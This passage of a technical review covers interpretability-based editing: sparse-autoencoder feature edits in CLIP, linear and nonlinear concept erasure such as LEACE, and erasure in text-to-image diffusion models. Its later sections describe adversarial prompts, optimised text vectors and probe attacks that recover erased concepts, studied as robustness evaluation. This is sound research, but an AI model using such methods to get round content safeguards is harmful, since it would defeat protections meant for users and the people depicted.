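A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1. In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. One of these made CLIP classify every image as a dragon. Across the deeper layers, 10 to 15% of features were steerable. CLIP's own neurons (the individual numbers in its representations) were steerable about as often, but there are far fewer of them. In a sample of a quarter of each, the features steered CLIP towards about 550 words and the neurons towards about 50.

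Steerability measures the effect of switching a feature on, but erasure requires switching it off. The dragon feature might turn any picture into a dragon without being necessary for recognising one, since other features may represent the scales and wings. Real objects were similarly hard to remove with ProjectAway. The steerability score also doesn't account for meaning, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promoted two synonyms.

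### Hair colour and backgrounds

Joseph and colleagues also switched features off, in two datasets where one property misleads the classifier. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, CLIP had to classify gender, and the misleading property was blond hair. In Waterbirds it was the background. They divided the training images into those with the property (*A*) and those without it (*Ā*), and selected every feature that was more active on the first set by at least a threshold *τ*:

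$$F = \{\, j : \mathbb{E}_{A}[f_j] > \mathbb{E}_{\bar{A}}[f_j] + \tau \,\}$$

They set these features to zero, chose the threshold *τ* on validation images, and scored the result on test images. In a strict version, they chose the threshold that was best for both overall and worst-group accuracy. In a relaxed version, they let accuracy on the other groups fall by up to 4% in return for a larger gain in the worst group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with layers numbered from 0 to 11.

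| Dataset | Unedited | Strict | Best layer | Relaxed | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8 | 81.1 | 7 and 8 | 86.7 | 9 |
| Waterbirds | 22.4 | 24.6 | 2 | 36.6 | 5 |

Switching off random features changed these scores by about a point at most. Switching off CLIP's own neurons, chosen in the same way, did not improve the Waterbirds score and raised the CelebA score to 80.6% at best. So the SAE isolated the misleading property better than the neurons did.

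The strict gains are small. The published CelebA percentages all fit a worst group of 180 images, which would make the improvement six images. The Waterbirds percentages fit a worst group of 642 images, which would make the improvement 14. The paper's summary table also makes the Waterbirds result look better than it was, because it pairs this gain with a different SAE's overall accuracy of 71.95%. The SAE that produced the gain had an overall accuracy of 68.99%, almost the same as the unedited model's.

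An edit can overfit one dataset because there are many possible features and thresholds to choose from. Joseph and colleagues compared 12 layers and up to five SAEs. The best layers in the table are those with the highest test scores, so those scores are probably somewhat too high. Some thresholds that did well on the validation images failed on the test images. With an SAE trained on Waterbirds, the relaxed edit to layer 1 was meant to raise worst-group accuracy but lowered it from 22.4% to 19.2%.

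The selection rule can also pick out features of the birds, not just the background. Most waterbirds in the training images appear on water, so bird features are more active on pictures with water backgrounds, and the rule can select "webbed feet" along with "lake". Switching off both would make a waterbird on land harder to recognise, which may partly explain why the Waterbirds gains were modest. Comparing backgrounds within each type of bird would avoid the problem.

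Both results show generalisation only to new photographs, because the images used to choose features and to score the edit came from the same dataset. There is better evidence that the SAE itself transfers. Joseph and colleagues trained some SAEs on ImageNet and others on the dataset they were editing for. Compared with the SAEs trained on the target dataset, the ImageNet SAEs did at least as well on CelebA and better on Waterbirds, where the SAE trained on Waterbirds produced no gain in the strict version. So an SAE trained on one dataset can supply useful features for another, though someone still has to choose among them using images from the second.

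### Written labels

The "iPod" weight edit stopped CLIP from classifying six objects by one written word, and later activation edits covered more words. In *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) matched each token inside CLIP to a phrase and set the tokens that matched phrases such as "This is a text" to zero. When they wrote "ocean" on satellite photographs of forests, CLIP classified only 1% of them as forest. The edit raised that share to 98%, compared with 17% when they removed random tokens. The method finds the writing in each image separately and does not need to be given the word.

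Joseph and colleagues test transfer more clearly. They took ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and made a copy with a misleading word added to each picture. They selected the last-layer features that were more active on the copy than on the originals, then added any features with similar directions, for a total of 495, about 1% of the dictionary. They then tested the edit on three datasets from other research groups. Defense-Prefix, the rival method, trains an extra token placed before each class name in the text.

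| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features off | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Compared with no defence, the edit improved accuracy on all three by 4 to 25 points, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 points. It beat Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one point, so the paper's claim of state-of-the-art performance depends mainly on using both methods together. The gains over no defence matter more for the question of transfer.

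The following table separates the datasets behind each of these results.

| Edit | Source of the features or descriptions | Images used to choose | Images used to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location heads off | Sentences from ChatGPT | None from Waterbirds; people chose from the descriptions | Waterbirds |
| Hair features off | SAE trained on ImageNet or CelebA | CelebA | CelebA |
| Background features off | SAE trained on ImageNet or Waterbirds | Waterbirds | Waterbirds |
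| Writing features off | SAE trained on ImageNet | ImageNet-100, with and without added words | Three other collections |

Edits that target written text may be unusually easy to carry over. Text looks much the same on a mug as on a dog, and developers can add it to any picture to make pairs of images that differ only in the text. They can't as easily make such pairs for a lake or a violin.

### One dictionary for several datasets

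Chatzoudis and colleagues' method, VS2, avoids choosing features altogether. It amplifies every feature that is active in an image, with no labels, and adds the resulting change to CLIP's vector. Because the decoder is linear apart from its offset, the effect has a simple form. If *α* is the overall strength, the new vector before rescaling is

$$x + \alpha(x - b) + \alpha(\hat{x} - x)$$

The first change pushes the image away from the offset *b*, which is close to the average training image, so it exaggerates whatever makes the image distinctive. The second adds the SAE's reconstruction error. The method should therefore work when the SAE reconstructs the image well and make results worse when it doesn't.

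Chatzoudis and colleagues tested this with a separate SAE for each of nine datasets, and with one SAE trained on the table's first three datasets combined. The scores are accuracies in per cent for CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Dataset | Unedited | Own SAE | Shared SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 64.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6 | 58.1 | 59.7 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8 | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| Caltech101 | 78.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
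| Flower102 | 63.7 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| Food101 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6 | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8 | 54.8 | 45.8 |
| Aircraft | 24.9 | 27.7 | 18.6 |

Results improved on every dataset when each had its own SAE. With the shared SAE, they got worse on three of the six new datasets and on CUB-200, which was part of its training data. The shared SAE's squared error on CUB-200 was almost twice the variation between the images, so always guessing the average would have been more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the error was about a fifth of the variation.

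As a safeguard, Chatzoudis and colleagues skip the edit for any image with a large reconstruction error. At one setting, this restored accuracy on Aircraft to 24.9% by leaving more than 99.9% of the images unedited. The safeguard prevents most of the harm but does not make the edit transfer. It failed on EuroSAT even at the most cautious setting, where 54% of images were still edited and accuracy fell to 30.4%, slightly lower than with no safeguard.

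The formula also raises doubts about what the SAE contributes. If the SAE reconstructed its input perfectly, the last term would disappear and the edit would just move each image away from the average, which requires no features. The main comparisons lack a control that moves images this way without an SAE. In another experiment, the researchers looked up the true labels of similar training images and used them to decide which features to amplify. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 82.0%, but the same procedure on CLIP's ordinary vectors reached 81.9%, so most of the gain evidently came from the labels.

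### From classification to captions and generated images

CLIP uses the same vector for classification and text-based image search, so any edit that changes its classifications can also change its search results. Switching off location heads helps with Waterbirds but would probably make a search for "a bird on a lake" less accurate. Gandelsman and colleagues applied their analysis to retrieval and to segmentation, where their method assigned 75.2% of pixels correctly, but they used the unedited model for both.

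Two other edits would not reach a VLM built like LLaVA 1.5, which takes its patch tokens from CLIP's second-to-last layer. Gandelsman and colleagues' edit changes only the final sum for the class token, and Joseph and colleagues' edit against written labels acts on the last layer. The hair and background edits act on earlier layers and could reach such a VLM, but Joseph and colleagues tested them only on classification.

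Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on other tasks in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (December 2025). They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the image encoders of LLaVA and of UnCLIP, which generates a new picture from CLIP's representation of an existing one. They gave LLaVA a blank white image, switched on one feature, asked for a one-word description, and measured how close the answer was to the feature's label. For UnCLIP, they compared the generated picture with the images that most activate the feature.

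In LLaVA, 19% of features scored above average on both this steering test and a measure of how well the label fits the feature, compared with 12% in UnCLIP. These shares depend on the thresholds, and lowering the one for steering raises LLaVA's to 29%. LLaVA's SAE had features for 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but for only 55% and 73% of two longer lists derived from ImageNet, even though its training images came from ImageNet. Missing features seriously limit edits to held-out categories, because an SAE edit for "violin" needs a violin feature, whereas ProjectAway can compute a vector for any object's name.

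Kulkarni and colleagues therefore discarded the lowest-scoring features, kept 30,000, and trained about 2,200 new ones for concepts a user had named. Average steerability in LLaVA rose by about 27%. Much of this gain comes from the selection, because they used the same score to discard features and to report the improvement. The new features were less steerable than the ones kept, but more steerable than the original average. In UnCLIP the gain was only 2%. For a LLaVA variant with a different image encoder, the paper reports 14% in its text, but its printed scores imply about 7%.

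Results on individual examples were mixed. The new feature for "mansion" made LLaVA answer "mansion", but the one for "canine" made it answer "computer". In UnCLIP, the original features often produced visual noise. The new ones gave cleaner pictures, though every type of feature sometimes failed.

The researchers also compared how steerable 1,329 concepts were in LLaVA and in UnCLIP. The correlation was 0.06, so a concept's steerability in one system was almost no help in predicting its steerability in the other. The systems use different CLIP models and layers, each has its own SAE, and the two scores measure different things, so this is not a clean test of one edit on two tasks. But a developer who wanted to reuse an edit would face most of the same differences and would have to choose and test the features again for each system.

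## What can linear erasure guarantee, and on which data?

The edits in the previous sections are supported only by experiments, but linear erasure is also supported by a theorem. Linear erasure changes a layer's representations so that no linear probe can detect a concept better than a constant guess, and the best-known method, LEACE, achieves this exactly. The proof covers only linear probes on the data used to fit the edit, so a linear probe may still detect the concept on other images, and a small neural network may detect it on any images.

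### When a concept is linearly guarded

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines linear guardedness using a probe's loss, the penalty minimised during training. A representation *h* linearly guards a concept if no linear probe *w·h + b* has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss used to train most probes.

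Let *z* be 1 for images with a dog and 0 for the rest, let *p* be the share with a dog, and let *μ₁* and *μ₀* be the mean representations of the two groups. Belrose and colleagues prove that *h* linearly guards "dog" exactly when *μ₁* = *μ₀*. This is the same as zero covariance between the representation and the label, because

$$\text{Cov}(h,z) = p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

If the two groups of images have the same mean, a linear probe with a convex loss can't beat a constant guess. Its average output over the dog images equals its output at their mean, and variation around that average can't reduce the expected loss. The probe therefore does no better than it would if every image were at its group's mean, where equal means would give every image the same output. If the means differ, a probe that starts from the best constant guess can lower its cross-entropy loss by shifting its weights slightly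 in the direction *μ₁ − μ₀*.

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers per image, with mean (0, 0) for images without a dog and (3, 1) for images with one. An engineer who notices that the first number tracks dogs might project out (1, 0). This leaves means of (0, 0) and (0, 1), so a linear probe can still read the dog concept from the second number. Projecting out (3, 1) instead moves both means to (0, 0), so the concept is linearly guarded.

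### INLP, R-LACE and LEACE

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) groups erasure methods by what they constrain. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and R-LACE are designed to make a trained predictor fail, while LEACE works directly on the covariance.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced INLP, which trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and repeats. One round is often not enough, because the weight vector need not point along the difference between the means. Suppose that in the example, the variance within each group is 1 for the first number and 10 for the second. The best linear classifier then gives the second number little weight, with weights proportional to (3, 0.1). Projecting them out leaves a difference of about (−0.03, 0.9) between the means. A second round would remove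 this difference, along with everything else in this two-number layer.

Larger layers have more dimensions to spare, but erasure can still do considerable damage. Belrose and colleagues used INLP to erase parts of speech from BERT, an early language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the means removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less.

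R-LACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), sets a projection *P* against a linear classifier with weights *θ*. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) gives the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_{n} \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\big)$$

where *x<sub>n</sub>* is a representation, *y<sub>n</sub>* its label and *ℓ* the loss. Training adjusts *θ* to reduce the classifier's loss and *P* to increase it, and *P* may remove only a fixed number of directions. One direction was enough for gender. Because R-LACE searches by gradient descent over a relaxed version of the problem, it usually only approaches guardedness. In Belrose and colleagues' test on BERT it brought gender classifiers close to chance. LEACE reached chance with a small edit and ran about a hundred times faster.

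LEACE requires the covariance to be exactly zero. Among the affine edits that achieve this, it picks the one that moves the representations least, measured by average squared distance. For a single yes/no concept, write *Δ* for *μ₁ − μ₀*, *μ* for the overall mean and *Σ* for the covariance matrix of the representations. If *Σ* is invertible, the published formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta}\,\Delta$$

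LEACE therefore measures the concept with the classifier's weights, which are proportional to *Σ⁻¹Δ*, but subtracts along the difference between the means. In the example with the noisy second number, if a representation differs from the overall mean by (0, 5), an ordinary projection along (3, 1) subtracts (1.5, 0.5) from it. LEACE subtracts only about (0.16, 0.05), because most variation in the second number is unrelated to dogs.

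The guarantee applies at the layer that LEACE edits. Later layers can get the concept from elsewhere, such as tokens that the edit did not touch. Belrose and colleagues therefore also fitted LEACE to each layer in order, passing the edited representations on to the next. When they erased part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B, a 2023 language model, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the increase came from losing that information and not just from disturbing the model.

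### The same edit on other data

Suppose the engineer applies the projection along (3, 1), which was fitted on photographs, to pencil sketches. Sketches without a dog again average (0, 0), but sketches with one average (3, 2). The projection subtracts 1.1 times (3, 1) from the second average, which leaves a difference of (−0.3, 0.9) between the two. A linear classifier can still use that difference to help predict whether an edited sketch contains a dog.

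A probe could read it more accurately if the sketches varied less. If both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a linear probe trained on the edited sketches would have an AUC of about 0.75. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the AUC would be about 0.99.

An edit that removes one direction transfers if and only if the new difference between the means is parallel to the old one. If dogs were more prominent in the new images, with a mean of (6, 2), the projection would still remove the whole difference. If the two differences are at an angle *θ*, an ordinary projection leaves a fraction sin *θ* of the new one. LEACE succeeds under the same condition, but when it fails it can leave a different remainder.

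Guarding "dog" guarantees nothing about a held-out category such as "violin", where the means of hallucinated and accurate descriptions may differ in another direction. Pooling the categories does not solve this. An edit that equalised those means across all of COCO would guard the pooled label, but invented benches and invented forks could still shift the representation in opposite directions.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed measurements on images. They applied LEACE to embeddings (whole-image representations) from four encoders, CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, using 85 pairs of attributes from the CelebA portraits. A linear probe trained and tested on the images used to fit LEACE had an AUC of exactly 0.5 every time. The theorem guarantees this result, so it is not evidence that the edit works on other data. On people whose images were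 not used to fit LEACE, linear probes had average AUCs between 0.538 and 0.554.

Protection fell only slightly for the new people, but they came from the same dataset. This tests for errors in estimating the means, which shrink as more images are used for fitting. More photographs of the original kind would not correct the error in the sketch example. There appears to be no published test of LEACE on a different collection of images.

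He and colleagues found that the guarantee can fail when only the mix of images changes. They took embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays, meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung, and tried to erase whether a chest tube was present, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. In one analysis, they fitted LEACE on the same embeddings that they tested, so the guarantee held exactly for the whole set. Within the two diagnosis groups, a linear probe that also received the diagnosis still detected the tube with AUCs of 0.564 and 0.530, where 0.5 is chance.

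These signals are weak, but sampling chance does not explain them. He et al. prove that when a concept is associated with another label, an edit cannot guard the concept both overall and within each group of that label unless it also destroys the linear signal for the label. If dogs and frisbees tend to appear together in COCO, an edit that guards "dog" across the dataset must either lose the linear signal for frisbees or leave dogs linearly readable in photographs with frisbees, without them, or both. If dogs remain readable, a new dataset with a different share of frisbees could expose a difference that cancelled out in COCO.

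LEACE also lowered a linear probe's AUC for detecting collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. An alternative from He and colleagues, which equalises the means within each diagnosis group instead of overall, kept the AUC at 0.865. A small neural network's AUC fell by only 0.021 after ordinary LEACE, so most of the diagnostic information was still in the embeddings in a form that linear probes could not use.

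### Equal means with different spreads

Suppose a representation is a single number, which is −1 or 1 for images without a dog and −5 or 5 for images with one, with equal probability in each case. Both means are zero, so the number linearly guards "dog", and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns to give the same answer for every image. A probe that squares the number first gets 1 for images without a dog and 25 for images with one, so it can classify every image correctly.

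The example also shows why the definition uses loss instead of accuracy. If the two groups are equally common, a fixed rule that predicts "dog" whenever the number exceeds 3 is right 75% of the time, even though it only applies a cutoff to a linear function. The theorem rules out a lower convex loss, but some cutoffs can still be useful.

Real image embeddings retain a lot of this non-linear information. In He and colleagues' portraits, the linear probes scored about 0.54 to 0.55 on new people, while non-linear probes (small neural networks) scored between 0.863 and 0.903. These results are a reason not to rely on Belrose and colleagues' suggestion that linear erasure might be enough in practice because networks seem to represent many features linearly. The later layers of a vision-language model are also non-linear, so guarding a concept at one layer does not prevent the rest of the model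 from using it.

An extension of linear erasure equalises groups' spreads as well as their means. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) prove that if two groups have the same moments (means, variances and covariances, and so on) up to order *N*, no polynomial probe of degree *N* can beat a constant guess on a convex loss. They derive QLEACE, which equalises means and covariances, and apply it to the pixels of three small-image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and SVHN. They then train new networks on the altered images to see how easily the networks can still learn the classes, rather than editing a trained model.

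LEACE consistently made learning slower, but QLEACE sometimes made it easier. With QLEACE on a standardised version of CIFAR-10, a learning-difficulty score rose from 7.14 to 11.41 for a simple feedforward network but fell from 5.09 to 1.67 for ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network. QLEACE transforms each class differently, and a sufficiently flexible network can learn to recognise the transformation. The method also needs each image's true label, so it could not correct hallucinations in new photographs, where the object's presence is uncertain.

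### Erasing a concept from every probe

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues conjectured that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical edit could hide a concept from every non-linear probe while preserving the rest of the representation. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, so an editor could not find what to remove.

Later work has clarified what such an edit would cost. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the edited representation and the concept, which rules out every probe. If *X* is the original representation, *A* the concept and *Z* the edited representation, the most that can survive is

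$$I(Z;X) \le H(X\mid A)$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty remaining about the representation once the concept is known. Suppose there are eight equally likely representations, four with a dog and four without. They carry three bits of information, and the edited version can keep at most two. One way to reach that limit is to pair each dog representation with one that has no dog and give both the same output. The method needs the full list of possible representations and their probabilities, and the paper assumes that the list is finite. An image encoder can produce representations outside any such list, so this guarantee also holds only for a particular distribution.

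Other methods train an edit to make the representation approximately independent of the concept. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain that the earlier *Kernelized Concept Erasure* maps representations into a larger space of non-linear features and performs linear erasure there, so it protects only against probes that are linear in those features. Obliviator instead minimises a measure of dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent. It uses a series of small networks and tries to preserve useful information at each step.

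*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) looks for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match. Its matching measure doesn't explicitly enforce equal means, so a linear probe can still recover the concept after the projection. The method therefore applies a version of LEACE first.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to produce a code and a decoder to rebuild the original representation from that code and the concept's label. The paper proves that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, the code loses only the concept. But training does not guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the representation, which is unrealistic for a concept such as "dog", because dogs tend to appear with leads, parks and people. In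 a simulation, small departures from independence caused only small losses.

Akbari et al. and Simai et al. both report good results, but on representations from language models, and they judge success by whether probes fail, which does not prove the information is gone. Akbari et al. themselves used a better classifier to recover gender from representations that earlier non-linear methods had edited. The closest counterpart on images is Quirke and Belrose's quadratic edits, which were unreliable.

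### What a probe can read after a text-direction projection

ProjectAway subtracts along the vector for an object's name, so the LEACE theorem covers it only under special conditions. Even an exact projection removes all linear information about "dog" only if the name's vector is parallel to the difference between the mean image tokens with and without a dog. In the two-number example, projecting out a name vector of (1, 0) would leave (0, 1) of that difference. If the name's vector and the difference had a cosine similarity of 0.75, about 66% of the difference's length would remain.

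CLIP provides indirect evidence that text and image directions do not line up by themselves. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) compared probes trained on image embeddings with probes trained on text embeddings. The similarity between their weights rose to 0.65–0.78 only after the researchers fitted a linear map from one space to the other. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) shows that text and image embeddings occupy two separate cones. ProjectAway uses the name's text vector itself, which includes whatever all text vectors have in common. Subtracting one text vector from another would cancel this shared offset, so the separation alone would not spoil a direction made that way. CLIP's output space differs from a layer inside LLaVA, where text and image directions may line up better or worse.

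The strength of the edit matters more. If the edit is applied to every token, any strength other than 1 only rescales the component. A newly trained linear probe can undo that by rescaling its weight on the component, so it would do exactly as well as before. ProjectAway skips tokens with a negative component, which makes the edit harder to reverse exactly but may not hide the object. Suppose the strength is 2, dog tokens have a component of 4, and other tokens have 0.5 or −0.5. After the edit, the dog tokens have −4 and the others have −0.5. A new probe can detect the dog from the large negative value, but a probe trained before the edit would count it as strong evidence that there was no dog. Testing only with the old probe would therefore make it look as if the edit had removed the information about the dog.

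He and colleagues observed a related overshoot in the X-rays when they tested a method that subtracts the overall difference between images with and without a tube. Much of that difference reflects the diagnosis, so among patients with the same diagnosis the method subtracts more than the tube added. Neural networks then detected the tube better than they had in the original embeddings, with AUC higher by 0.066 to 0.142. The equivalent test for ProjectAway would train new probes on the edited image tokens, but nobody seems to have published one.

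### When changing the output is enough

If a developer wants captions to stop mentioning dogs that aren't there, it mostly doesn't matter whether a probe can still detect "dog" in the model. Removing the concept altogether would be a mistake, because the model still has to describe real dogs. The developer needs the correction to work on the images that users will submit, and linear guardedness does not establish that it will.

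Changing the output is enough only while the part of the system that reads the representation stays the same. Belrose and colleagues measured the gender gap in how often a classifier correctly identified people's professions from BERT's representations of short biographies. LEACE reduced the average gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. A developer who fine-tunes a vision-language model after editing it could lose the benefit in the same way, and a user's question may draw on the concept in a way that the caption test did not cover.

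A hospital that shares embeddings cannot rely on a fixed classifier, because each recipient trains its own. In He and colleagues' main test on the X-rays, the erasure passed the usual check, with a linear probe scoring an AUC of 0.5 (chance) on the fitting data. They then selected an attack from two candidates, a linear probe and a small neural network. On new patients, it still detected who had a chest tube among people with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771.

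## Do erasures in image generators cover new wordings and new contexts?

Researchers can test erasure more directly in an image generator than with a probe, by asking for the erased object and looking at the picture. Most leading methods stop a model from drawing an object when the prompt names it. They work less well when the prompt only describes the object, or when the model finishes a picture that another model began. The methods that work best in these two cases also do the most damage to the model's ability to draw other objects.

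### How text steers the picture

Most erasure studies edit Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model from 2022. In training, a diffusion model sees pictures mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, write the mixture at step *t* as

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

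where *z₀* is the picture in compressed form, *ε* is the noise, and *α<sub>t</sub>* and *σ<sub>t</sub>* set the proportions. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each of, say, 50 steps.

A text encoder from CLIP turns the prompt into one vector per word or word fragment. The network's cross-attention layers use these vectors to update each part of the picture. The model usually makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with empty text, and exaggerates the difference between them. An edit can therefore change how a word affects the picture or which pictures the model can generate.

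### Three ways to erase an object

UCE, a 2024 method, edits the cross-attention weights with a formula and needs no training. Suppose that *W* is a matrix that converts word vectors into the information the picture takes in, *c* is the vector for the word to erase, *r* is a replacement, and *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are words to protect. In its simplest form, the edit finds the matrix *W′* that minimises

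$$\lVert W'c - Wr\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert W'p_j - Wp_j\rVert^2$$

If *A = ccᵀ + Σp<sub>j</sub>p<sub>j</sub>ᵀ* is invertible, the solution is

$$W' = W + W(r-c)\,c^\top A^{-1}$$

This is a rank-one update, like the one that made a classifier treat snowy road as road. For any other word *q*, the output shifts by *W(r − c)* times the number *cᵀA⁻¹q*. Suppose "dog" is (1, 0) and the only protected word, "chair", is (0, 1). The number is then 1 for "dog" and 0 for "chair". If "puppy" is (0.6, 0.8) and "wolf" is (0.6, −0.8), both get 0.6, so the edit moves both 60% of the way to the replacement. We want it to move "puppy" all the way and leave "wolf" alone. A developer can add synonyms to the list of words to erase and similar animals to the list of words to protect, but has to think of them in advance.

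ESD, from 2023, fine-tunes the model instead. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, give its objective for a newer kind of generator. In Stable Diffusion, the equivalent is to train the model so that its prediction for the concept *c* matches

$$\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c) - \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

where ∅ is empty text and both predictions come from the original model. If one number in the prediction is 2 for empty text and 5 for "dog", then with *η* = 1 the target is −1. The edited model learns to steer away from dogs about as strongly as it used to steer towards them. A version called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes weights throughout the denoising network.

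Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the target, which makes the model less likely to generate such pictures. The method does not protect the model's ability to generate anything else, so developers have to stop after a few steps.

Of the three, UCE depends most directly on interpretability, because it uses knowledge of the weights through which words affect the image and treats those weights as an editable memory. ESD-x edits the same weights but finds the changes by training. ESD-u and gradient ascent use no finding about where the model represents the object. Comparing them with the others shows whether a test can tell erasures apart. If an object returned after every kind of edit, the test itself might be supplying it.

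### Seven methods on the same objects

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, compared seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides UCE, the two versions of ESD and gradient ascent, they tested:

- **Task Vector**, which fine-tunes the model to draw the object more often and then subtracts that change from the original weights.
- **RECE**, which repeats a closed-form edit, each time removing text vectors that still bring the object back.
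- **STEREO**, which searches for prompts that bring the object back and fine-tunes the model against them.

The erasures covered ten objects: church, golf ball, parachute, French horn, chainsaw, cassette player, airliner, garbage truck, tench (a fish) and English springer spaniel. They also covered the styles of Picasso, Van Gogh and Andy Warhol. At least six of the objects have no COCO category.

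A classifier then judged whether the pictures showed the erased object. The table gives its accuracy in per cent. Lower is better except in the last column, which covers concepts the edit was meant to leave unchanged. The unedited model scores 78.0 on the erased objects.

| Method | Plain prompt | Optimised text vector | Adversarial prompt | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
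|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods pass the plain test, so a developer who saw only that column would have no warning of the results in the others. For the optimised-vector test, Lu and colleagues used example pictures to search for a text vector that makes the edited model draw the object. This tests whether any text input, even one that matches no real word, can still produce the object. With UCE, accuracy rose from 4.4% to 71.2%, close to the unedited model's. The adversarial test is narrower because it searches for a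 prompt rather than any text vector.

In the completion tests, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finishes the picture. The original model may therefore have already supplied a rough outline of the object. But an outline alone is not enough to produce a recognisable object. When the original model ran the first 10 steps, the model edited with UCE produced a recognisable object in 62.1% of cases, and the one edited with gradient ascent did so in only 3.2%.

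General damage cannot explain all of that difference. Gradient ascent heavily reduced accuracy on unrelated concepts, to 52.2% compared with 75.0% for UCE. But if it had only made the model worse at drawing everything, the erased objects should still have appeared in a similar share of pictures.

The ranking depends partly on how much training the researchers used for each method. They ran gradient ascent for 60 steps on most concepts and 10 on two others, and ESD for 200 steps. Later tests with language-model agents found that more training can make ESD considerably more thorough. The table compares seven particular settings, and a stronger version of ESD or a gentler version of gradient ascent might fall between the current results for those two methods.

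### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues propose that erasure can work in two ways. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes what the words steer the model towards, but the model can still draw the object if something else steers it there. In destruction-based removal, the words still steer the model towards the object, but the edit has made pictures of it so unlikely that the model draws something similar instead.

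Lu and colleagues tested this idea by using CLIP's representations to compare the pictures a model draws as an edit gets stronger. They expected a model that avoids an object to drift towards the varied pictures it draws without any prompt, and a model that has lost the object to settle on a consistent substitute. ESD led to varied pictures, while gradient ascent and Task Vector often converged on one alternative. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that avoids an object can sometimes settle on a consistent substitute too.

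UCE and both versions of ESD behave like avoidance throughout, and gradient ascent behaves most like destruction. The others are harder to classify. RECE resisted adversarial prompts fairly well (7.2%) but not optimised vectors (58.2%). STEREO resisted both, but when it completed pictures left partly drawn after 10 steps, the object returned in 21.2% of them. STEREO trains against adversarial text, so it may have learned to block text that leads to the object but can still complete a partly drawn one.

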